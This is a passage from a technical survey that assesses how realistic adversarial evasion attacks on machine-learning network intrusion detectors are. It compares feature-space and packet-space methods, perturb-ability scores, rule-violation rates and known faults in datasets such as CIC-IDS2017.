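| UNSW-NB15 | 89.12 | 16.43 | 62.23 | 65.71 | 46.84 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 95.30 | 5.59 | 70.96 | 70.10 | 70.29 |
| CICDDoS2019 | 99.77 | 1.27 | 84.19 | 94.91 | 82.80 |

Without a filter, plain FGSM lowers the detector's accuracy far more than NetDiffuser does on all three datasets. With MANDA as a filter, NetDiffuser lowers it more than FGSM does, and the difference is about 15 percentage points on UNSW-NB15 but less than 1.5 on the other two. The difference is larger for some other detectors, reaching almost 30 points for a five-layer network on CICDDoS2019. On UNSW-NB15, filtering made the detector less accurate against NetDiffuser, which means that MANDA removed too many records that the detector would have classified correctly.

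Kumar and colleagues define attack success as the relative fall in accuracy after filtering. On UNSW-NB15, this gives 47.45% for NetDiffuser and 30.18% for FGSM. Without the filter, the figures are 26% for NetDiffuser and 82% for FGSM. These are not evasion rates, because accuracy also falls when the detector mistakes benign traffic for an attack, an outcome they count as a possible aim of the attacker. They argue that a moderate fall in accuracy is an advantage because operators are less likely to notice it. But operators of a live network rarely know which flows are malicious, so they couldn't observe accuracy directly.

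Accuracy fell only modestly, so if the distances cover all the generated flows, they mostly describe flows that didn't fool the detector. On CICDDoS2019, for example, the one-layer detector still classified 94.91% of records correctly after NetDiffuser's FGSM attack. The paper doesn't give separate distances for the flows that did fool it, which are the ones an attacker would use.

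## Checking realism with packets

Rule checks and distances both use only the numbers in a record. But an attacker sends packets, and the detector's extractor computes those numbers from them. A record that no packets could produce will never reach the detector, even if it does well on both measures.

The main argument for testing packets directly is that a record computed from traffic someone has sent is possible by definition, so it satisfies even the rules that nobody has written down. The flow in the previous section with 90 packets in 10 seconds looks odd beside its reference sample, but sending those packets would show that it can exist. Packets are also needed to find out whether the attack still works, because a flow record doesn't show whether a password guess reached the login page. On this view, violation rates and Wasserstein distances are indirect substitutes for testing packets.

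An attacker who broke into the detector could edit the records inside it. But Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022) argue in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that someone with that much control over the defence has more direct ways to do damage.

### From a record back to packets

Let $\varphi$ be the feature extractor, which computes the record $\varphi(z)$ from a packet sequence $z$. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain why such a mapping is usually hard to reverse. Their experiments are on Android malware, but their formal argument also applies to traffic.

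Different packet sequences can give the same record, so one record can describe both traffic that works and traffic that might not. The example flow in the first section had packets of 40, 40, 120, 200 and 100 bytes. Swapping the first and third packets and keeping the send times changes none of the features. But the connection then opens with a 120-byte packet, although opening packets ordinarily carry no data.

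Other records come from no packets at all, like the altered flow whose smallest packet was larger than its average.

Even when suitable packets exist, changing them also moves features that the attacker did not choose to alter, as the delayed packet did in the discussion of the Unrealism Index. Pierazzi and colleagues write the result as

$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $x$ is the original record, $\delta$ is the intended change and $\eta$ contains the side effects. In the padding example from the first section, suppose the attacker wanted to change only the total bytes. On the scaled features, $\delta$ is 0.01, but the padding also raises the mean packet size by 0.02 and the rate by 0.002. The side effects are more than twice as large as the intended change.

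elShehaby and Matrawy call these "collateral damage features" in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024). From their reading of published attacks, they estimate that padding alone could affect 5 of the 47 features in UNSW-NB15 and 11 of the 88 in an improved version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a packet-level attack exists only if some permitted change to the record would fool the model. They also prove that such a change is enough to guarantee an attack if the attacker can produce every permitted change exactly, without side effects. Attackers can do this with images, but generally not with flow records.

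The first result suggests a use for feature-space tests. If no permitted record can fool a detector, no packets can either. But this holds only if the search is exhaustive and the rules permit every record that packets could produce. If a researcher limits each feature to its range in the training data, an attacker might fool the detector with traffic outside that range, even though the search found nothing.

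### Four conditions for a working attack

Pierazzi and colleagues require anyone designing such an attack to state four kinds of constraint. The traffic examples in the table are illustrations that do not come from their paper.

| Constraint | Meaning | Example for traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The changes an attacker is able to make | A sender can delay its own packets but cannot shorten the server's replies |
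| Preserved semantics | The altered object still does what the original did | A port scan returns the same list of open ports |
| Plausibility | The object looks genuine to a person who inspects it | An analyst reading the capture sees nothing contrived |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Automatic processing without machine learning does not spoil the attack | A firewall that drops malformed packets lets the traffic through |

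The second constraint is that the modified attack must still do what the original did. Class-specific rules are an attempt to approximate this constraint from the record alone. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence as passing a chosen set of tests. The result therefore depends on which tests are chosen. For example, if the only test is whether a port scan finishes, a scan that misses half the open ports would still pass.

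Plausibility often requires human judgement, so measuring it on thousands of flows takes a lot of work. The preprocessing constraint needs adapting for networks because Pierazzi and colleagues require preprocessing to leave the object unchanged, and every router adds a little delay. For traffic, a better test is whether the flow still evades the detector and carries out the attack after those delays.

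### What an attacker can know and control

These constraints concern the traffic. Apruzzese and colleagues assess five elements of the target system to determine what an attacker needs to find that traffic.

| Element | What the attacker might have | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Read access, write access or neither | Reliable access is unlikely, especially to a vendor's data |
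| Feature set | Full, partial or no knowledge | An expert can guess some features, but knowing all of them is hard |
| Detection model | Full, partial or no knowledge | Unlikely |
| Feedback from the detector | Unlimited, limited or none | Limited feedback is possible; unlimited feedback generally requires a copy of a commercial product |
| Depth of manipulation | Changes to traffic or to features | Changing traffic is realistic; changing features requires control of the detector's extractor |

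Their most realistic attacker alters traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data. Few studies had tested such an attacker. In their survey of the literature up to March 2021, only 5 of 39 entries altered traffic, and 17 checked that the altered samples kept their integrity and malicious logic.

One of the five, which assumed only partial knowledge of the features, reduced detection from 99.9% to 70%. Another evaded a botnet detector in almost 80% of cases after dozens of queries. Apruzzese and colleagues consider the second scenario less feasible because the attacker needs the detector's answers. A packet sequence that can be sent can therefore still be hard for a realistic attacker to find, and a replay test would not reveal that difficulty.

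### Turning the view into measures

The packet view leads to five measures. The first four follow an adversarial example from the record to the target, and the fifth rates the features.

| Measure | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of target records for which packets can be found | A search program and the detector's extractor | Whether the packets do anything; a failed search does not prove that none exist |
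| Gap between intended and re-extracted features | Packets, saved or captured, and the same extractor | Whether a host accepts them |
| Share of replayed flows that the receiving host accepts | A live host, running the right service | Whether the attack works |
| Share in which the attack function survives | A vulnerable target and a test of the attack's effect | Targets with other settings |
| Sender's control over each feature | A dataset and knowledge of networks | Whether several features can change together |

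For the first measure, the researcher has to decide how close the packets' record must be to the intended one. If $x'_i$ is the intended record and $z_i$ the best packet sequence found for it, the share for $N$ examples is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\lVert \varphi(z_i) - x'_i \rVert \le \varepsilon\big]$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The second measure is the average of $\lvert \varphi_k(z_i) - x'_{ik} \rvert$ for each feature $k$. Reporting it separately for each feature shows which ones packets cannot reproduce. In the padding example, the gap is 0 for total bytes, 0.02 for mean packet size and 0.002 for the rate.

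To test whether a live server accepts altered traffic, the test bed has to open new connections and send the traffic through them. Replaying an old recording doesn't work, because a TCP server picks a new starting sequence number for each connection and the client must acknowledge it. The recorded acknowledgements are wrong, so the connection fails regardless of how the traffic was altered.

How to test whether an altered attack still works depends on the attack. For password guessing, a researcher can count the guesses that the server processed. For denial of service, they can measure how many legitimate requests fail. They should also run the original attack on the same test bed, because if it fails there too, the altered version's failure doesn't show that the alteration broke the attack.

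These rates are most useful when researchers measure them all on the same starting set of examples. Suppose a researcher starts with 1,000 altered records, of which 850 evade the detector. They find packets for 400, a host accepts 300 of those flows, and the attack works in 240. The detector then scores the records re-extracted from those 240 and misses 60. The usable share is 6% of the original records, compared with an 85% evasion rate before the packet checks. Reporting only the last step, where 25% evade, would hide the earlier losses.

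elShehaby and Matrawy rank attacks by practicality in a similar order. The least practical alter features and disregard the constraints, and the next level obeys them. At the third level, the attacker alters traffic that still works as traffic but no longer does harm, such as a denial-of-service attack with huge delays between its packets. Only the fourth level preserves the attack as well.

### Scoring the sender's control over features

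elShehaby and Matrawy's perturb-ability score rates how easily an attacker can alter a feature through traffic without breaking the connection or the attack. It runs from 0 to 1 and is the geometric mean of five values:

$$PS = \sqrt[5]{PS_1 \cdot PS_2 \cdot PS_3 \cdot PS_4 \cdot PS_5}$$

| Value | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| $PS_1$, critical fields | 0 for a protocol, address, port or similar field; otherwise 1 |
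| $PS_2$, possible values | 0 if the feature has only one value; rises evenly from 0.5 for two values to 1 for 255 or more |
| $PS_3$, correlated features | $0.5 + 0.5/2^c$, where $c$ is the number of correlated features |
| $PS_4$, access | 1 if the sender can change the feature directly or through one highly correlated feature; 0.5 if only through several; 0 if not at all |
| $PS_5$, whole-flow features | 0.5 if changing the feature means changing the whole flow, as with a mean; otherwise 1 |

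If any component is zero, the whole score is zero, so high values elsewhere can't offset it as they can in the Unrealism Index. For example, if duration has two correlated features and every other value is 1, its score is about 0.91. The protocol scores 0, and a mean packet size with two correlated features scores 0.79 because $PS_5$ is 0.5.

Features that score 0 are in the low class, and features that score 0.87 or above are in the high class. The 0.87 threshold is the fifth root of 0.5, so a feature is still in the high class if one of its five values is 0.5 and the others are 1.

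| Dataset | Low | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 25 | 4 | 18 | 47 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (improved) | 38 | 19 | 31 | 88 |

The score is easy to compute because it requires no packets, but it understates the difficulty of side effects. $PS_3$ never falls to 0.5, so no number of correlations alone can move a feature out of the high class. elShehaby and Matrawy limited this penalty deliberately because some attackers make changes without following a gradient. They also say that practitioners can and often should recalibrate the thresholds and formulas.

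Two other limits of the score matter more for judging realism. It doesn't distinguish between increasing and decreasing a feature, although a sender who can easily lengthen a gap between packets may be unable to shorten it. It also gives a feature the same value for every attack. The longest gap between packets is in the high class, but changing it can harm the attack, as in elShehaby and Matrawy's own example of a denial-of-service attack ruined by delays.

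### What survives the conversion

There are few published figures on how many feature-space examples survive replay against a live host. The closest recent result is in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026), which studies PANDA, an attack that represents 235 packets as an image. Each row is a packet, and each column is one bit of its timing, addresses, ports or length. An attacker alters the timing bits and translates the image back into packets.

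The altered images clearly shifted the detector's error while they were in memory. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved them as packet captures and read them back, the scores returned almost to those of the original malicious traffic. They attribute this to rounding, since the saved time gaps must be whole microseconds, and to the requirement that timestamps move forward.

The step size is probably another cause. It was 0.5, and the bits start at 0 or 1, so after clipping each bit either keeps its original value or becomes exactly 0.5, which no packet can contain. The translation is reversible for images made from packets, but an altered image may not correspond to any packets.

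This affects the results for the two proposed detectors of adversarial traffic. One caught 38,947 of 39,058 adversarial images, but these were the versions in memory. The other caught 1,323 of 1,342 samples from saved captures, but those samples had probably lost most of their evasive effect. Neither figure measures how well the detectors would catch packets that still evade the intrusion detector. The study also doesn't report the share of examples that survived saving, and re-reading a file doesn't test them against a live host.

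Even methods that generate packet changes directly can depend on packets that have not been sent yet. When *NetGuise*, the method for disguising traffic from a censor's classifier, had access to the whole opening of a connection before changing anything, its traffic passed as the chosen application in 82.0% of cases on one dataset and 81.8% on another. When it had to finalize each packet without access to the next, the rates fell to 33.2% and 5.6%. The packets in the first test obeyed limits on size, order and delay, but producing them live would have required knowing later packets in advance.

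The fall might be smaller for an intruder who scripts an attack and so knows their own packets in advance, though not the server's replies. However, the intruder lacks the cooperating relay that *NetGuise* assumes beyond the censor, since the target of an attack won't help to remove padding.

Sending packets doesn't by itself show that an adversarial example is realistic. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) describes an earlier study that injected altered packets back into a traffic flow, and criticises it for not explaining well enough how the traffic stayed realistic and functional. A study that reports how many packets it sent would also need to report how the host responded and what effect the attack had.

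### PLAA and its anomaly scores

*PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) constructs adversarial flows one packet at a time and then computes the flow record, which prevents many arithmetic faults. It tested five types of attack from three datasets against six detectors. On average, 92.78% of previously detected flows evaded the detectors.

Even so, You and colleagues write that a gap remains between their traffic and real traffic, and they define three anomaly scores to measure it. For a flow of $n$ packets,

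$$A_l = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{p'_i - p_i}{p_i} + \frac{h'_i - h_i}{h_i}\right)$$

$$A_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|t'_i - t_i|}{t_i}, \qquad A_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|s'_i - s_i|}{s_i}$$

where $p$ is the payload length, $h$ the header length, $t$ the gap before the packet and $s$ the traffic rate. A prime marks the altered value. The next table gives the average length, time and rate scores, in that order, for the flows that evaded each detector. Leaving out the failures makes sense here, since an attacker would not use them.

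| Attack | Deep neural network | CNN-LSTM | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow denial of service | 0.232 / 0.056 / 0.386 | 0.346 / 0.076 / 0.572 | 0.341 / 0.032 / 0.630 | 0.206 / 0.064 / 0.327 | 0.293 / 0.098 / 0.444 | 0.267 / 0.104 / 0.389 |
| Probe | 0.453 / 0.497 / 0.273 | 0.531 / 0.489 / 0.385 | 0.506 / 0.587 / 0.268 | 0.448 / 0.462 / 0.297 | 0.657 / 0.728 / 0.339 | 0.746 / 0.819 / 0.370 |
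| Brute force | 0.426 / 0.257 / 0.473 | 0.496 / 0.131 / 0.761 | 0.354 / 0.220 / 0.400 | 0.393 / 0.215 / 0.470 | 0.493 / 0.306 / 0.521 | 0.573 / 0.289 / 0.665 |
| Generic | 0.389 / 0.473 / 0.207 | 0.473 / 0.541 / 0.263 | 0.512 / 0.476 / 0.371 | 0.387 / 0.274 / 0.392 | 0.451 / 0.397 / 0.361 | 0.276 / 0.368 / 0.135 |
| Fuzzers | 0.137 / 0.217 / 0.047 | 0.187 / 0.097 / 0.253 | 0.169 / 0.130 / 0.184 | 0.208 / 0.146 / 0.236 | 0.192 / 0.084 / 0.277 | 0.158 / 0.164 / 0.131 |

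(The paper prints the time score for brute force against logistic regression as "0.0.215". The other values in that cell indicate 0.215.)

The length score is signed, unlike the other two, so increases and decreases can cancel. If one 100-byte payload grows to 150 bytes and another shrinks to 50, with the headers unchanged, the score is 0, but it would be 0.25 with absolute values. PLAA only lengthens packets, so the cancellation shouldn't affect this table, but it would distort a comparison with a method that also shortens them. The formula also divides by the original payload length, which is zero for many ordinary packets, including most that open a TCP connection.

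The rate score appears to add no information. In all 30 cells, it matches this expression to three decimal places:

$$A_s = \frac{1 + 2A_l}{1 + A_t} - 1$$

For slow denial of service against the deep neural network, for instance, (1 + 0.464) / 1.056 − 1 = 0.386. This is how much the payload bytes per second would rise in a single flow if the payloads grew by $2A_l$, the gaps grew by $A_t$ and the headers stayed the same. Averages of rates measured on many flows would not match it so exactly. You and colleagues probably calculated the rate scores from the other two averages, so only two of the table's three measures of realism are independent.

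All three scores also measure distance from the original attack rather than from benign traffic. Earlier in the paper, You and colleagues criticise $L_p$ distances for doing the same thing, and argue that obeying the protocol matters more than resembling the original.

The scores are more relevant to whether the attack still works, which You and colleagues judge by stated requirements. For example, a slow denial-of-service attack needs a low rate, suitable flags and certain fixed content, while password guessing needs a high rate and fixed content. PLAA keeps the original payload, adds to it, and penalises changes in rate. But You and colleagues don't put a number on "low" or "high". In the slow denial-of-service flows, the rate changed by 33% to 63%, which they acknowledge conflicts with the nature of the attack. They don't say how large a change would stop the attack from working.

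For password guessing, the rate score can be misleading. Against the deep neural network, the brute-force flows had a rate score of 0.473, which by the formula above means that bytes per second increased. But the gaps between packets were 26% longer, so the attacker sent about 20% fewer packets per second. If each guess takes the same number of packets, the attacker made fewer guesses per second even though the byte rate rose.

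You et al. do not report replaying their traffic against a live target. They write that their evaluation relied heavily on datasets and that they plan to work with real malicious traffic next. PLAA therefore gives better evidence that the traffic could exist than a direct edit to a flow record does, but only indirect evidence that the attacks still work.

### One test bed is not every network

Even a full replay shows only what happened on one network with one target. The Slowloris flow with a 32-second gap fails against a server that closes idle connections after 30 seconds, but might succeed against one that waits for 60. Network capacity also affects the result. In tests of *NetGuise* on an emulated network, no packets were lost while demand stayed below the capacity of the narrowest link, but losses grew once demand exceeded it.

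This objection weakens some conclusions more than others. One success is enough to prove that certain traffic can exist and do harm. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a different server might have accepted the same packets. The objection affects survival rates most, since they depend on the target's settings and the network's delays as well as the attack. Researchers can address this by repeating the test with several timeouts, link capacities and server versions, and reporting the range of results.

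The effort of replaying examples is less of an obstacle, because a random sample is enough. If a researcher replays 100 randomly chosen examples and 24 still carry out the attack, the survival rate for the whole set on that test bed is probably between 17% and 33%. That range is wide, but a violation rate calculated from a million records doesn't measure how many of the attacks still work.

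## Whether genuine traffic obeys the rules

A violation rate counts against an attack only if genuine traffic seldom breaks the same rules. For example, if 30% of an attack's examples break a rule but 28% of the records it started from already did, the attack raised the violation rate by only two percentage points.

The share of genuine records that break at least one rule is the false violation rate. For $M$ genuine records $r_i$, it is

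$$F = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[g_j(r_i) > 0 \text{ for at least one } j]$$

If $F$ comes from the same records that the attack altered, then the alteration made at least $V - F$ of the examples invalid. In this example, that is only 2%. Similarly, JSMA's examples seemed to break the addition rule on UNSW-NB15, but the unaltered records may have broken it too.

### Where the rules come from

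Researchers take rules from protocol standards, from the arithmetic of the feature extractor, or from patterns in data.

Protocol standards are the same on every network, but records of genuine traffic can still break rules taken from them. The standards govern packets, while the rules are checked against records that a program made from the packets. CICFlowMeter, the program that produced the flow records in CIC-IDS2017, closed a TCP flow at the first packet with a FIN flag, which one side sends when it has no more data to send. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, point out that a TCP connection ends only when both sides have sent a FIN. CICFlowMeter put the leftover packets in a new flow, so ordinary connections produced records of TCP flows with no opening handshake.

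The extractor's arithmetic gives exact rules, such as rate equals total bytes divided by duration. These hold on any network, provided the code matches its documentation and everyone uses the same settings. The settings can be hard to establish. Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022) write in *Network Intrusion Detection* that CICFlowMeter closes a flow when its duration exceeds 120 seconds, which would make a record of a ten-minute flow impossible. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) describes the same setting as closer to an idle timeout, which closes a flow only after a period without packets. If that is right, a genuine flow could last for hours.

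Patterns in data are the easiest rules to obtain, because a program can find them without an expert. The simplest pattern is a range. For example, if no flow in the training data lasted more than 100 seconds, a flow of 101 seconds is invalid. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much traffic the researcher recorded and where.

### How often a genuine flow leaves the range

Suppose a researcher has $n$ genuine values of one feature and then records another. Assume the values are continuous, so that no two are equal, and exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Each of the $n+1$ values is then equally likely to be the largest. The new one is the largest with probability $1/(n+1)$ and the smallest with the same probability, so

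$$P(\text{outside the range}) = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

With 100,000 training flows, this is about 0.002% per feature. The chance that at least one of 80 features is out of range is at most the sum of the 80 chances, 0.16%, or about 1 genuine flow in 600. The true figure is lower because some features rise and fall together.

This error is small but grows quickly as the sample shrinks. Some methods, such as Vitorino and colleagues' A2PM, learn a separate range for each class of attack, and some classes have very few flows. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) trained detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 with just 72 web attack flows. A range learned from those 72 would exclude a new web attack flow 2.7% of the time on each feature. If 80 features were independent, 89% of new flows would be out of range on at least one. Real features are far from independent,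 so the rate would be lower, but it may still not be negligible.

The calculation also fails for traffic from another day or another network, because those values aren't exchangeable with the training values, and no formula limits how many fall outside the learned range. In an extreme case, CICFlowMeter's features for active and idle time once encoded an absolute timestamp, an error that Engelen and colleagues report correcting. A range learned on Monday would exclude every such timestamp from Tuesday.

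Ordinary traffic drifts less. In one of Zaro's tests, the detectors trained on the earliest 70% of each class of traffic, with a threshold meant to raise false alarms on 1% of benign flows. On the latest 30%, they raised false alarms on 1.4% to 1.6% of benign flows. This test concerned detector thresholds, not ranges, and all the traffic came from one network over five days. Traffic on another network could easily differ more.

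### Faults in a popular dataset

CIC-IDS2017 has about 2.8 million flow records, and many of them break sensible rules before any attacker modifies them. Rosay and colleagues found 34 miscalculated features in the published files. The version of CICFlowMeter that produced those files isn't public, so they looked for causes in a later version, where 23 of the errors remained. For each fault, the last column of the table below gives a rule that genuine records would break as a result.

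| Fault | Extent | Source | Rule that genuine records break |
|---|---|---|---|
| A TCP flow closes at the first FIN, and the leftover packets form a new flow | 25.9% of all flows | Engelen and colleagues | A TCP flow contains an opening packet |
| Active and idle times contain a timestamp | All active and idle features | Engelen and colleagues | Longest idle period ≤ duration |
| Connections that carried no attack data have an attack label | 652 of 679 cross-site scripting flows | Engelen and colleagues | A web attack sends data to the server |
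| The first packet's length counts twice | Mean, standard deviation and total length | Rosay and colleagues | Total bytes = packets × mean size |
| Division drops the fraction | 11 features | Rosay and colleagues | Download/upload ratio = one packet count ÷ the other |
| Push and urgent flags in each direction are never counted | 4 features | Rosay and colleagues | Total flags = flags sent + flags received |
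| ICMP traffic appears as TCP, as UDP or as neither | Not reported | Rosay and colleagues | Exactly one of TCP, UDP and ICMP applies |
| Rows contain no values at all | More than 280,000 | Rosay and colleagues | Any rule that needs a value |

The double counting can make a genuine flow break one rule but not another. The flow from the first section had packets of 40, 40, 120, 200 and 100 bytes. If the first length counts twice, the total becomes 540 bytes and the mean, now over six lengths, becomes 90. The record still lists five packets, and five times 90 is 450, so an exact check that the total equals the packet count times the mean would reject the flow. The ordering rule still holds because the mean is between the smallest and largest packet lengths.

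Wrong labels matter most for class-specific rules. Two-thirds of the flows labelled as botnet traffic were failed or empty connections. The dataset's largest denial-of-service class, DoS Hulk, came from an outdated tool that was supposed to hold connections open for about two minutes but asked the server to close them. Anyone who wrote down what a Hulk attack should look like would find that the real records don't comply. (Engelen and colleagues' table gives 447,362 as the number of attack flows they relabelled as merely attempted. That is exactly the number of benign flows lost in the previous step of their repair. The attack classes together shrank by only 9,103 flows, which is probably the correct figure.)

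Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues found errors in the CIC-IDS2017 packet capture itself, including packets out of order and packets recorded twice (*Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset and the Significant Differences in Detection Performances It Makes*, 2023). Packets out of order could give a negative time gap, which breaks an obvious rule. Duplicates are harder to notice because they raise the packet count, the total and the rate together, so these values stay consistent with one another. Liu, Engelen and colleagues reported many further errors in CIC-IDS2017 and its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and rebuilt the data (*Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, 2022).

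*Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists Improved CIC-IDS2017, Improved CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and LYCOS-IDS2017 as repaired versions that researchers can now use. But the repairs define a flow differently. Engelen and colleagues' extractor keeps a TCP flow open until both sides have sent a FIN. LycoSTand, which Rosay and colleagues wrote to replace CICFlowMeter, closes the flow at the first FIN and discards the packets that follow. The rule that a normally closed connection has a FIN from each side would therefore hold in one repaired dataset and fail in the other, although both describe the same packets.

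### Clipping, rounding and reordering

Zaro's study, which used Liu and colleagues' repaired data, is an example of careful current practice with feature-space changes. Removing duplicates and ambiguous records left about 1.7 million flows with 82 features, 42 of which the attacker could change. After each change, the program clipped values to the training range, rounded features that must be whole numbers, and put each minimum, mean and maximum back in order.

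These steps remove the most obvious faults. In the altered flow from the first section, the smallest packet is 65 bytes and the mean is 50. Reordering would swap these values, which corrects their order. But the record would still list a total of 1,000 bytes, while ten packets averaging 65 bytes should total 650.

Zaro then checked eight identities, which are equations that CICFlowMeter uses to compute one feature from others. All the unaltered test flows satisfied them. After alteration and repair, an average of 74% to 93% of flows broke each identity, depending on the attack and the size of the change. The share of flows that broke at least one identity must be at least as high. Even the smallest changes, about 18% for a typical feature, gave averages of 74% to 81%.

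The comparison is unusually convincing because Zaro reports both numbers. The false violation rate of zero is not surprising, since the extractor computed those features from the same equations and Zaro had already removed rows with missing or infinite values. But it does rule out that the altered flows inherited their faults. Zaro gives no such figure for the range rule. By the earlier calculation, with 80,000 benign training flows and 82 features, no more than about 0.2% of benign test flows should fall outside the range, as long as the training and test flows come from a random split.

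Zaro also repeated the attacks with the eight identities recomputed after every step. The strongest attack against a convolutional network had left it detecting 18.7% of malicious flows, and with consistent records it detected 20.7%, a difference well within chance. The other three detectors barely changed either. So a violation rate of over 74% was accurate as a count of broken records but a poor guide to how well a consistent attack would do. (The study's main finding concerns something else: detectors that withstood altered versions of known attacks still missed between 24% and 77% of flows from kinds of attack absent from their training.)

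Zaro acknowledges that satisfying the eight identities doesn't guarantee that any packets could produce the record.

### Learning the rules from traffic

Several researchers have tried to extract rules from a dataset automatically, as in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020). *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of how this can go wrong.

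Their method first uses a clustering program to divide the values of numerical features into intervals. It then lists every possible rule of the form "this feature has one of these values, or that feature has one of those". The program reads the real records in the training data one at a time and deletes every rule that a record contradicts. The remaining rules form the rule list.

The setting $k$ limits how many values a rule may list for each feature. A rule that lists more values is easier for genuine records to satisfy, so the program keeps more of these rules. A high $k$ therefore produces a long, strict set of rules, and at the maximum $k$ the program accepts only combinations it has already seen. Setting $k$ to 1 gives the most permissive set.

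Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate the method with services that need particular protocols. Remote login (SSH) uses only TCP, time synchronisation (NTP) uses only UDP, and name lookup (DNS) can use either. Now suppose that the training data happens to contain no DNS over TCP, which is genuine but less common. Working through the algorithm gives these results:

| Combination | Genuine? | In the training data? | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ |
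|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH over TCP | Yes | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| DNS over TCP | Yes | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| NTP over TCP | No | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| SSH over UDP | No | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| DNS over UDP | Yes | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| NTP over UDP | Yes | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |

The permissive list makes both kinds of error, rejecting a genuine combination and accepting an impossible one. Adding one DNS flow over TCP to the training data would fully correct the strict list, but it would leave the permissive list with no rules, so all six combinations would pass.

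Sheatsley and colleagues tested the method on NSL-KDD and on a dataset of phishing websites, with $k$ set to 1. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of features, so they cut NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11. Up to 82% of the examples PGD produced broke the learned rules.

They also measured a false violation rate, which few studies of this kind do. They learned rules from NSL-KDD's training records alone and checked them against its 22,544 test records. About 1.7% broke a rule, a small fraction of the rate for PGD. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the rules used against PGD came from the whole dataset, including the test records. Still, the gap is wide enough to leave little doubt that PGD broke patterns that genuine NSL-KDD records mostly follow.

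The rule counts are less reassuring. The training records were consistent with 5,874 rules, and the whole dataset with 5,330. If the intervals were the same in both runs, the test records contradicted 544 rules, about one in eleven, that had held for more than 125,000 training records. Those rules had held only by chance. More data, or data from a modern network, would presumably contradict others. On a network with a million flows a day, a false violation rate of 1.7% would also mean that 17,000 genuine flows were classed as invalid every day.

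Some of the surviving rules match what an expert would write. For example, a connection that the server refused has zero bytes, and a packet whose source and destination are identical never gets an answer. Other rules describe particular attacks. One reflects how probes spread failed connections across many machines, which a new kind of probe might not do. Rules over intervals also can't express an exact sum, so this method would probably miss most of the faults that Zaro's eight identities caught.

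The algorithm assumes that the data contains no errors, which is a serious problem for datasets like CIC-IDS2017. It deletes any rule that even one record breaks, so if the extractor once records ICMP traffic as TCP, the algorithm may permanently lose a correct rule about TCP. An expert's rules would stay on the list and reject the faulty but genuine records. The same errors can therefore lower the violation rate in a study that uses learned rules and raise it in one that uses an expert's rules.

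### Loose rules and tight rules

Every kind of rule involves a similar tradeoff. Suppose a rule requires total bytes to equal the number of packets times their mean size, but the extractor rounds the mean to a whole byte. Three packets totaling 100 bytes have a mean of 33.3, which is recorded as 33, and three times 33 is 99. An exact check rejects this genuine flow. Allowing an error of half a byte per packet fixes the problem, but in a flow of 10,000 packets it also lets an attacker add 5,000 bytes to the total without changing anything else.

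Slightly narrowing each feature's range can exclude much of the genuine traffic. A researcher who distrusts extreme values, for example, might use the middle 99% of each feature's values instead of the full range. If 80 features were independent, 55% of genuine flows would then fall outside at least one of the ranges.

How strict the rules should be depends on what the researcher wants to show. Loose rules are better for showing that an attack's examples are impossible, because a record that breaks even those is almost certainly invalid. Showing that the examples are realistic requires strict rules, since passing a loose check proves very little. Sheatsley and colleagues chose the permissive setting because it gives the attacker the most room, so a detector that withstands attacks in that setting should also withstand them under stricter rules. This choice makes sense for testing a detector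 but would be a poor one for certifying that an attack is realistic.

Researchers can use the false violation rate to measure whether the rules are too tight. To measure whether they are too loose, researchers can deliberately corrupt genuine records, for instance by raising the total bytes by 10% without changing the mean, and count how many still pass.

### What to publish beside a violation rate

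Much of this uncertainty would disappear if every study reported the violation rate alongside a false violation rate measured on genuine traffic that was not used to make the rules. Sheatsley and colleagues' 1.7% and Zaro's zero come close to this, but in both cases the genuine records came from the same dataset as the rules. Traffic from another network, processed with the same extractor and settings, would be a much harder test, particularly for ranges and learned patterns. That traffic should include malicious flows as well as benign ones, because attackers start from malicious flows.

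The test doesn't need much data. If none of 3,000 independently chosen flows breaks a rule, the true rate of violations on that network is very probably below 0.1%. Researchers should report the rate for each rule as well as overall, because one bad range can make a list of sound equations look unreliable.

When a rule fails on genuine traffic, using a second extractor can help explain why. CIC-IDS2017's packet captures are public, so a researcher can run both LycoSTand and the corrected CICFlowMeter on them and apply the rule to each set of records. If the rule fails with only one extractor, the likely cause is how that extractor builds or measures flows. If it fails with both, the rule is probably wrong.

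## Why distances and rule checks disagree

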